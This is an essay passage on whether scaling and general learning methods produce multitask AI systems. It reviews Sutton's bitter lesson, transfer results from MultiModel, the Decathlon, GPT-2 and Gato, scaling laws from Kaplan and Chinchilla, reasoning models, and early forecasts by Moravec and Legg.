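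Sutton replied that the idea was totally general, and that "it was not their ambition to have one agent across those games". He argued that a person lives in one world that may contain both chess and Atari, so the two are different states of that world rather than separate tasks. He would rather ask how well learning transfers from one state to another. When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown as much transfer as a general agent would need, Sutton answered, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere."

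Sutton is right that separate networks were a choice. The DeepMind teams do not report trying and failing to train one network for both chess and Go, although Patel described the framework as unable to produce one. Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning to train single networks on sets of Atari games, so the strict form of Ord's first explanation can't be right. But MuZero was no evidence that general systems were possible, because nobody had tried to build one with it.

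### A world of narrow products

Suppose a company owns the best learning program ever written. A customer brings a task, a way to score answers, and either a simulator or a set of examples, and the program trains a network that outperforms every hand-built system. Chips get cheaper and the networks improve. After thirty years the company sells 10,000 different networks, including one that reads X-rays and one that plays bridge, and each can do only the task it was trained for.

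In this world, the bitter lesson holds without exception, and so does the first premise of the narrowness argument, that every successful system is narrow. More compute doesn't change this, because a larger bridge network only plays better bridge. The successes of general methods, however many, therefore cannot by themselves show that a general system will follow.

This world could still be dangerous, since a customer might order a network that designs pathogens. And if the company also automated the work of choosing tasks, collecting data and scoring answers, the whole factory would be a general system made of narrow parts. But to get from the bitter lesson to a single network with many abilities, we need four more premises:

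1. One training objective covers many tasks, and the input indicates which of them to do.
2. The data are varied enough to include those tasks.
3. The network has enough capacity, roughly its number of weights, to learn them together.
4. Learning some tasks helps with others.

The last premise is about transfer, which researchers can measure. The transfer from task B to task A is the score on A after training on both, minus the score on A after training on A alone. It can be positive, zero or negative.

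A huge network could learn sixty games with no transfer between them by using different weights for each one. A sixty-first game would then take as much training as the first. With positive transfer, new tasks take less training, and a system may eventually do some of them with none. That would remove much of the human work that Etzioni pointed to.

### Ten tasks as questions

Small cases of transfer were known well before large language models. *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015) describes a translation network that improved when it was also trained to caption pictures, with five training updates on captions for every 100 on translation. Its score rose by 0.7 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a translation matches human ones.

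Two years later, *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) described MultiModel, a single network trained on eight tasks: speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, grammatical parsing and four kinds of translation. Smaller networks converted sound, pictures and text into a common format for the main network, which all the tasks shared, and a command such as "To-English" specified the output. MultiModel scored well below the best specialized systems, with 86 percent accuracy against 95 percent on ImageNet (allowing five guesses) and 30.5 BLEU points against 40.5 on English-to-French translation.

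McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, used a simpler way to give one network ten language tasks: they wrote each task as a question about a passage. Requests for a summary, a translation or a judgment of a film review's tone all had the same form. The network had no parts reserved for particular tasks, and only the question indicated which task to do.

Both teams compared joint training with training on one task at a time:

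| Network | Task | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModel | Classifying images (accuracy) | 67% | 66% |
| MultiModel | English-to-German translation (accuracy per token) | 71% | 72% |
| MultiModel | Speech recognition (accuracy per token) | 23% | 41% |
| MultiModel | Parsing (fully correct sentences) | 11.7% | 14.5% |
| Decathlon | Answering questions about a passage | 75.5 | 70.8 |
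| Decathlon | English-to-German translation (BLEU) | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Decathlon | Turning requests into database queries | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Decathlon | Extracting kinds of facts absent from training | 15.6 | 28.0 |

Joint training helped MultiModel most on the tasks with the least data. Even when the only other task was ImageNet, the share of sentences it parsed correctly rose from 11.7 to 12.7 percent. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that the tasks share some basic computations. That would be remarkable for photographs and grammar, but a gain of one percentage point is weak evidence for it. The joint network for all eight tasks also had 240 specialized subnetworks, compared with 60 for each single-task network, so part of its advantage may come from extra capacity.

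The Decathlon results are less favorable to joint training, which made the network worse at some familiar tasks, though better at unfamiliar ones. Its translation score fell by more than a third, perhaps because ten tasks had to share the weights that one task had used before. But its score nearly doubled on the one task that tested kinds of facts it had not trained on, such as who illustrated a book. It also judged the tone of Amazon reviews correctly 82 percent of the time without having trained on them, and did only slightly worse when the researchers replaced the answers "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry".

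### GPT-2 and the tasks already in text

In February 2019, a month before Sutton's essay, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described the systems of the time as "narrow experts" and suspected that training on single tasks was a major reason they generalized poorly. But they doubted that people could assemble enough tasks by hand. A learning system typically needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize well, and if each task counts as one training example, the ten in the Decathlon were far too few.

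Their solution was to let the model find tasks in ordinary text. Web pages contain questions followed by answers, articles followed by summaries, and English sentences followed by French translations. A model that predicts each token from those before it has the loss

L = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

where sᵢ is the i-th token. If the text consists of an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation, the terms for the French tokens are exactly the loss that a translation system would minimize. A model that predicted all such text perfectly would therefore also translate perfectly. This meets the first premise in principle, though it doesn't guarantee that a real model will learn the task in a reasonable time. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found learning from plain prediction much slower than explicit training.

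For the second premise, OpenAI's researchers collected the text of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. For the third, they trained four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the largest model could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarization without being trained for any of these tasks.

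Some of GPT-2's results were impressive. It scored 55 out of 100 on a test of answering questions about a passage. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on 127,000 examples, although people score 89. On a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, accuracy rose with model size, from 46 to 55, 60 and 63 percent.

Some of GPT-2's results were poor. It answered only 4.1 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues called its performance without task-specific training far from usable in practice.

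The translation result is the most informative about transfer. The team had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data and was surprised that the model could translate at all. A later check found only 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. The model still scored 11.5 BLEU points from French to English, but only 5 from English to French. Its knowledge of English evidently made up for some of its ignorance of French. The model was not designed to translate and did not do it well. The best system that had also learned without translated examples scored 33.5 from French to English.

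### Gato: 604 tasks, uneven transfer

GPT-2 only produced text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to games and robots with DeepMind's Gato, which had 1.2 billion weights. They turned all the data, including words, image patches, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints, into one sequence of tokens, and Gato learned to predict the next word or action. For most control tasks, its input usually began with an example of the task to show which task to do.

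Gato trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. The task count somewhat overstates its range, because 254 of the tasks took place in a single family of simulated 3D worlds. Most of the experts were themselves narrow AI systems. For the games, other networks first learned to play by reinforcement learning, and Gato then learned to imitate their recorded play. Gato therefore showed that one set of weights can hold hundreds of skills, but not that one system could have discovered them all.

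Here too, the general system did worse than a specialised one. Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size that the team trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44. Less than a tenth of Gato's training was on those games, so we can't tell whether it was too small to learn so many tasks or had too little practice at Atari. Reed and colleagues had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

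They also tested transfer directly. They left four tasks out of training, then taught them to a smaller version of Gato from a limited number of demonstrations. To see what the earlier training had contributed, they compared versions that had trained on different data:

- On balancing a simulated pole, training on everything helped most. Training on only text and images didn't help.
- On a simulated assembly task, training on everything again helped most, but training on only text and images made the network worse than one with no earlier training.
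- On collecting apples in a 3D world, text and images did help, perhaps because the scenes looked fairly natural. Experience of other tasks in the same world was enough for a nearly perfect score.
- On the Atari game *Boxing*, the network with no earlier training did best. The team guessed that the game looked too different from everything else.

Transfer was much stronger between similar tasks. Gato's training in stacking blocks had only covered putting a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with a real robot, while a network that learned from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. The researchers had also mixed in some simulated demonstrations, which may account for part of the difference. *RoboCat* (2023) used Gato's training procedure for 253 robot tasks and still needed 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each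 new task with a real robot.

These systems have since been superseded. A leading model in 2026 can read text and pictures, write and run programs, and carry out a long task from a plain description, without demonstrations. It mostly acts by writing text or code, so a new task seldom needs a new kind of output. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the same network on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. This shows that one network can learn many things from rewards, which settles Ord's question in practice, at least for networks that first learned from text.

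*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still lists generalizing to unseen environments and tasks as a challenge for agents that must act in many settings.

### Does training produce good generalization?

Sutton has a deeper objection that also applies to current models. He told Patel that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting weights in training, and many different settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well. Only some of them will also work on new data, and Sutton thinks nothing in the algorithm favors those. When a network does generalize well, he argues, it is because researchers kept changing the design until they found one that did.

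Patel answered that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving almost any problem like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. Sutton replied that nobody knows what was in these models' training data. He added that finding a problem's only solution isn't generalization, a term he reserved for cases where a system could have gone several ways and picks a good one.

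This reply leaves out the fact that a learning system can fit the same training data in different ways. There are a trillion ways to pair two numbers below a million. A network trained on a million of these sums could fit them perfectly by memorizing a table or by learning to carry digits. Each sum has only one right answer, and both methods give it for every sum in the training data, but only carrying works for the rest. A network that gets new sums right has therefore generalized well in Sutton's own sense. Varied data help explain how this happens, because the more different sums a network has to fit, the harder it is to fit them with a table.

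The possibility that a model has already seen the answers seriously weakens most tests, but it can't explain solutions to problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's agents could not have remembered a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because none existed. Their solution is probably the best recent evidence against Sutton's objection, but it isn't decisive, because the agents also searched a great deal and Sutton had made an exception for mathematics.

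Programming is closer to what he asked for, since a program can meet its specification in many ways, some tidy and some sloppy. Patel pointed out in 2025 that models were getting better at choosing designs that developers like. Sutton could attribute this to the people who train the models, and he would be largely right, because companies reward good code. That explanation is harder to apply to an ability those people did not expect, such as GPT-2's ability in French. Researchers chose that model's design and tuned each version's learning rate, but they did so to improve its predictions of English web pages.

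Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by fixing a network's design and training settings, varying only the amount and variety of data, and measuring performance on tasks they select afterwards. If performance improved, changes in the design could not be the reason. Sutton could still say that people had found a good design in the first place, but the narrowness argument depends on people having to find a new design for each task, and in this case they would not have to.

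Sutton's other piece of evidence, catastrophic interference, is stronger. A network trained on something new often loses what it learned before. Gato's training avoided this by mixing many kinds of task into every step. That works when all the data are available at the start, but a system that keeps learning while in use would have to keep practicing its old skills or protect them some other way.

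## The scaling hypothesis

In the imaginary world of 10,000 narrow networks, the bitter lesson holds but general AI never arrives. Anyone who expects general AI in our world has to explain why a single network would gain new kinds of ability as it grows, and the scaling hypothesis offers an explanation. Its best-known statement is in Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and almost the same design.

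### A strong version and a weak one

According to the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need no further inventions once they have a network design that they can enlarge and use on many kinds of data with little change, such as the transformer. Branwen writes that they can then simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". He compares this to the human brain, which looks much like an enlarged primate brain.

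The weak scaling hypothesis holds that general intelligence has many parts, such as long-term memory, exploration and a model of the world, which researchers have to invent and tune one by one. On this view, compute still matters because each part improves with scale and because compute helps researchers find the right algorithms. Branwen inferred from DeepMind's projects that it held this view, and thought that OpenAI had bet on the strong version.

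| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter lesson | Which methods win at a given task | Hand-built systems that stay ahead as compute grows |
| Weak scaling hypothesis | How a general system comes about | One uniform network that gains the missing abilities just by growing |
| Strong scaling hypothesis | How a general system comes about | Abilities that stay missing until someone invents a part for them |

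The strong hypothesis contradicts the third premise of the narrowness argument, which is that more data and faster computers will not supply the missing abilities. A believer in the weak version can accept that premise and still expect general AI, because researchers may find the missing parts one at a time.

### Why predicting text might require reasoning

Branwen's argument for the strong version starts from the task of predicting text. Suppose a model gave probability p to the character that actually came next. Its loss on that character is −log₂ p bits, so it loses 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 8 bits if p was 1/256. As training continues, the average loss falls in stages:

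| What the model has learned | Loss per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 bits |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur | About 5 bits |
| Which words exist, and how to punctuate | 3 to 4 bits |
| Which words tend to appear together | Under 3 bits |
| Enough grammar for sentences to make sense | About 2 bits |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 bits |
| What a person knows | About 0.7 bits |

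These figures are only illustrative. Branwen based them on watching small networks that predict one character at a time.

Each stage brings a smaller gain than the one before, though the later stages involve harder skills. Branwen's example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, in which the next word should be "she". A model that can't connect names with pronouns gives "he" and "she" even odds, which adds 1 bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 70 or so characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Errors of reasoning add even less. A model might write that someone is alive and, ten sentences later, that the same person is dead. Branwen estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

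People use facts, logic and guesses about each other's motives when they write, and these leave traces in text. A model that captures more of them can always predict text a little better. Once it has learned spelling and grammar, it can reduce the loss further only by getting the hard cases right, which Branwen summarises as "the last bits are deepest". Training that keeps lowering the loss must therefore eventually produce something like reasoning.

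A network could also lower its loss by memorizing. Branwen expects it to do this first, and to learn general procedures such as addition only once there are too many cases to memorize. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, adds that a model will absorb an enormous number of facts before it learns much reasoning. Facts help with prediction all the time, whereas questions that need reasoning rarely come up.

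### Branwen's own objection

Branwen calls this argument "logically impeccable" but says it never struck him as convincing. Computer scientists know several procedures that can solve any problem in theory but are useless in practice. AIXI, for example, is a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. It would act extremely well, but no computer could run it.

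The same point applies to text. A table listing the most likely next character after every possible passage of 100 characters would predict very well without any reasoning, but with 26 letters and a space it would need 27¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴³. We dismiss the table because of its size, so we can't ignore size when we consider neural networks.

Branwen lists several ways prediction could have failed for similar reasons. Learning to reason might take more text than exists. Networks might have to be impossibly large, or the transformer might stop improving at some mediocre level. A model might also use all its capacity on facts and never learn to reason. The argument describes what a nearly perfect predictor could do, but not whether training one is practical. That depends on how quickly the loss falls as models grow, which researchers can measure.

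### How fast the loss falls

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that neural networks' errors fell along predictable curves as training data grew. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits them with early evidence that this happens across tasks and kinds of data.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the measurements that Branwen relied on. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found three power laws:

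L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. L is the average loss per token in nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit and equals about 1.44 bits. Each law holds only when neither of the other two quantities limits the model's performance.

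The exponents are small, so progress is steady but expensive:

| What increases | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16% | About 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 20% | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 11% | About a million-fold |

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered very little when its total size was fixed. A transformer with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on kinds of text absent from the training data. Loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on familiar text.

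This answers part of Branwen's objection, because the loss fell fast enough that companies could afford to keep lowering it for some time. But the laws are curves fitted to data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* notes that it remains unclear why loss follows a power law, so we have no theory that predicts where the curves will stop holding.

### Larger models or more text

Training a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models*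 (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their own exponents for loss, by which extra text lowers the loss faster than extra weights do. Kaplan and colleagues favored larger models on the grounds that they learn more from each token.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) got a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as much text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per weight.

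DeepMind's researchers traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to how the earlier models had been trained. Developers usually shrink the training steps toward the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so when they read off the loss partway through, the steps had not yet shrunk. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

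DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, where both models scored close to chance.

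Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for even a perfect predictor. The other terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little text. Gopher's limited size adds only 0.05, but its limited text adds 0.25. For Chinchilla the figures are 0.08 and 0.16, so its total loss is lower. We shouldn't take the decimals too seriously, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, challenges the original confidence intervals, one of which was only a thousandth wide. The conclusion about equal growth is safer, because three different methods gave nearly the same result.

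The correction made the scaling hypothesis depend much more on the supply of text, though it didn't refute the hypothesis. DeepMind estimated that a model with 10 trillion weights should train on 216 trillion tokens. That makes Sutton's complaint about the finite internet more serious than it looked under the 2020 rule.

### What GPT-3 learned to do

GPT-3 was the first large test of whether a falling loss would bring new abilities. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, the one people mean by GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (3,640 petaflop/s-days) to train. Its loss was close to the value predicted by extending the earlier power law by two orders of magnitude.

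Brown and colleagues then gave the models tasks in text without changing any weights. The input contained an instruction or some worked examples, usually between 10 and 100, followed by a new case. A model that picks up the task this way is doing in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the models had to answer from memory. The percentage of correct answers rose with size:

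| Weights | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

The best system built for such questions scored 68.0 percent. It had trained on them and could look things up in 21 million documents. GPT-3 scored higher without either advantage, and the narrowness argument gave people no reason to expect that kind of result.

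Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The 13-billion-weight model got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit ones less than 10 percent of the time, while GPT-3 scored 100 and 80 percent. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the loss curve, though Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Memorization doesn't explain the jump. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, also looked like those of someone doing the calculation.

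It is less clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in its input. The examples may only have shown it which of its existing skills to use, as surely happens in translation. The best evidence that it learned something new comes from an artificial task, removing stray symbols from inside a word. GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with many. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so it seems to have learned the task from the examples.

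GPT-3 also had some odd failures. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. None of the eight models could reliably spell a word backwards, partly because a token usually covers several letters at once.

### What a thousand times more compute would bring

Branwen used the formula L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048) for GPT-3's results, where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.048), or 0.718, which lowers it by 28 percent to about 1.24.

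He compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he thought had halved the loss from about 3.3 to 1.73. He appears to have mixed up his units. He got 3.3 from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, so that figure is in bits. GPT-3's 1.73 must be in nats, because the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which is in nats, gives almost the same value for GPT-3's compute, 1.76, and Brown and colleagues found that their models continued that trend. GPT-2's loss in nats was ln 10, or 2.30, so GPT-3 reduced it by about 25 percent.

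The correction seems to strengthen Branwen's case. He was asking what another 28 percent would bring if 50 percent had brought in-context learning, and if 25 percent was enough, the next step looks more impressive. But his formula has no floor and would eventually predict a loss of almost zero. Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out that their trends must level off. They guessed that this might happen at a loss of about 1.7 nats and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute, though they thought the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor at 1.69 for a different collection of text. If either estimate is roughly right, no model will reach a loss of 1.24.

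The total loss is a poor measure of progress because most of it is an unavoidable floor. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with GPT-3's size and training text has a loss of 2.00, of which 0.31 is avoidable. With 1,000 times the compute and 20 tokens per weight, the loss would be 1.79, of which 0.10 would be avoidable. The total would fall by only 11 percent, but the avoidable part would fall by about two thirds. If the last reductions in loss really do require the deepest understanding, the avoidable part is the better measure of progress.

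### Predicting as well as a person

Branwen suggested a milestone for the strong hypothesis: if a model predicted text as well as people do, at about 0.7 bits per character, it would be hard to deny that it understands. Chinchilla roughly reached that figure in 2022, with 0.67 bits per byte on a collection of web pages and 0.71 on a collection of books. In English, a byte is usually one character. Yet Chinchilla answered only 32 percent of the college mathematics questions correctly, when guessing would get 25 percent.

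The comparison is rough because people and models predicted different texts, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's training data may have included some of the test material. A more basic problem with the milestone is that Branwen's full condition required the model to match a person on every string of text, and an average can't establish that. A language model stores far more names, quotations and standard phrases than any person does, so it predicts slightly better on nearly every page. It can then do much worse on the rare passage that needs reasoning and still match the human average.

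The prediction argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. A model has to reason only when it is so close to the lowest achievable loss that it has nothing else left to improve, and we know only roughly what that minimum is. Before that point, models with the same loss may reason well or badly.

### The return of search

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that scaling up prediction on its own "is likely to hit limits". They noted that the training loss gives every token the same weight, whether or not it matters, and that a useful assistant has to take actions toward a goal. They proposed further training with reinforcement learning as one remedy.

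Like other transformers, GPT-3 also had to produce each token with a fixed amount of computation, about 2 FLOP per weight, however hard the question was. But if a model writes out 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, it uses about 10,000 times as much compute with the same weights. It can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, which is a form of search. In 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* gave this kind of "inner monologue", together with tree search, as a reason to think automated theorem proving might be about to improve suddenly.

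In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to do this. In this kind of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12 percent of the problems. The full o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each, 83 percent by taking the most common answer out of 64, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI reported steady gains from both more reinforcement learning and more computation at run time. For its successor o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI increased both tenfold and again reported clear gains.

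Training and run-time search can partly replace each other. In 2021, Andy Jones measured this for the board game Hex with programs like AlphaZero, and found that ten times more training could cut the search needed during play by a factor of about 15.

Reinforcement learning for language models has its own scaling curves, but they have a different shape. In October 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities reported experiments that had used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted the formula

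S = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where S is the share of problems solved, S₀ the share at the start, A the ceiling, and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 40 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent and B is 1. It reaches 50 percent when C equals M, 58 percent with ten times as much compute, and 59.8 percent with a hundred times as much. After that, more compute achieves almost nothing unless someone raises the ceiling.

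The team found that some details of the method affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. With a stable method, they could predict the result of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early part, but people had to find a good method first.

Extra computation also helps networks that have not learned from human text. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch that apply the same block of weights several times before they act. On 31 tasks, including simulated robotics and puzzles, more repetitions generally helped, though on many of the puzzles the benefit peaked at about five repetitions. In tests on longer versions of some tasks than the networks had trained on, the repeating networks mostly did better than ordinary ones with up to five times as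 many weights. On one version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbors, every design except the repeating networks failed almost completely.

Ghugare and colleagues also proved that on some tasks, a system with too little computing time must do arbitrarily worse than one with more. In some of these cases, the limited system performs perfectly on every training task but fails on infinitely many longer ones. The theorem doesn't identify which practical tasks are like this, but it does mean that Branwen's worry about a design that stops improving was reasonable for a model that has to answer at once.

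### Which version does this support?

Some people took the strong hypothesis to mean that prediction alone, at a large enough scale, would produce general intelligence. Nobody has tested that to its limit, because companies added reinforcement learning first. They evidently found that it produced reasoning more efficiently than further training on prediction, which counts against this reading as a practical forecast.

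Branwen's own statement was broader. His essay describes OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning algorithms on top of large, simple networks, and reasoning models fit that description well. Reinforcement learning was decades old and was not designed for mathematics. The same network predicts and reasons, without a separate planning module like AlphaGo's tree search. When DeepSeek trained a model this way without first giving it worked solutions, its attempts grew longer during training and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had programmed it to.

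A defender of the weak version can answer that planning was one of the parts DeepMind had always thought necessary. Researchers had to add it rather than just make models larger, and they took more than four years after GPT-3 to do it well. They also had to supply problems with checkable answers. The Meta experiments suggest that the choice of method limits what compute can achieve.

The evidence seems to fit a position between the two. Scaling one recipe was not enough, but what had to be added was a single general method that improved many skills at once, rather than a separate invention for each ability. That is much closer to the strong version of the hypothesis than to copying a brain module by module. It also weakens the narrowness argument. Even if scaling alone would not have produced reasoning, the added method was already familiar, and OpenAI's researchers had named it in the GPT-3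 paper.

The strong hypothesis becomes true by definition if every general method that works counts as scaling, because no invention could then count against it. A fair test has to name the missing abilities in advance, as *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* did for two of them in 2022. Branwen predicted that the largest vision models would stop misclassifying images altered to cause errors, such as Brooks's taped stop sign, without any research aimed at the problem. He also expected that continued training at scale would be enough for models to keep learning throughout their lifetimes without losing old skills. In notes from 2025, he marks the first prediction as not yet proven and says that research continues to support the second strongly, but that nobody yet uses such learning in practice.

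## Was multitask generality predicted?

Branwen set out the scaling hypothesis after seeing what GPT-3 could do. People can usually find a theory that fits a known result, so the hypothesis deserves more credit if someone used it, or the bitter lesson, to predict a single system with many skills before one existed.

A forecast can be right about some things and silent on others, so it helps to separate four grades of prediction:

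1. The direction: general methods will beat hand-built ones as compute grows.
2. The mechanism: a network that learns to predict varied data will pick up many skills.
3. The particular ability: a model of a certain size will be able to, say, add three-digit numbers.
4. The date.

A prediction of the direction alone could come true in a world of 10,000 narrow networks. A prediction of the mechanism contradicts the skeptics' premise that more of the same will not help. Anyone who wants to prepare for dangerous AI would also like to know which ability will appear and when. Only what people wrote or said publicly before the event should count, because people tend to remember their own predictions as better than they were.

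### What the believers had written

Sutton predicted only the direction of progress. He published his essay a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, but it mentions neither language models nor a single system that does many tasks, and it gives no dates. When Patel asked him in 2025 what had surprised him most in his career, he began with language models: "That was a surprise, it wasn't expected. Language seemed different." He found their success gratifying because he had always rooted for simple principles, but he had not inferred it from the bitter lesson.

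In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he put its equivalent at 100 trillion instructions a second. He extended the trend in prices and expected a $1,000 machine of that power in the 2020s. This forecast held up well. A graphics card that went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money, does roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

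Moravec also expected learning to replace hand-written code as programs grew. He imagined big computers "at the factory" that would learn from large training sets and copy the results into many smaller machines, which is roughly how AI companies work now. His factory computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots. Training GPT-3 would have taken one of his brain-sized machines a century, or five weeks on a machine 1,000 times faster.

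He was wrong about the route. He expected robots to repeat the brain's evolution in stages, starting with perception and movement, but programs wrote passable essays before robots could reliably fold laundry. He also doubted that anyone would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitating one person.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, came closest to forecasting a general system. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) records that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 2018 to 2036. In December 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learned, and would solve simple problems it had not met before.

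That is a forecast of multitask generality with a specific date, and a fairly good one. By the end of 2019 separate networks had each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all. In 2022 Gato combined vision, movement and language in one network, but not hearing. Legg was a few years early, but hardly anyone else was forecasting such a system. He did not say that predicting text would play a large part in it.

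Ilya Sutskever made his best-known early statement about scaling in a December 2014 talk on machine translation. He said that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big neural network on a big data set. He reasoned that a person can recognize an object in a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period, so a ten-layer network should manage anything a person can do that quickly. His claim did not imply multitask generality, because each data set might still produce a separate narrow network.

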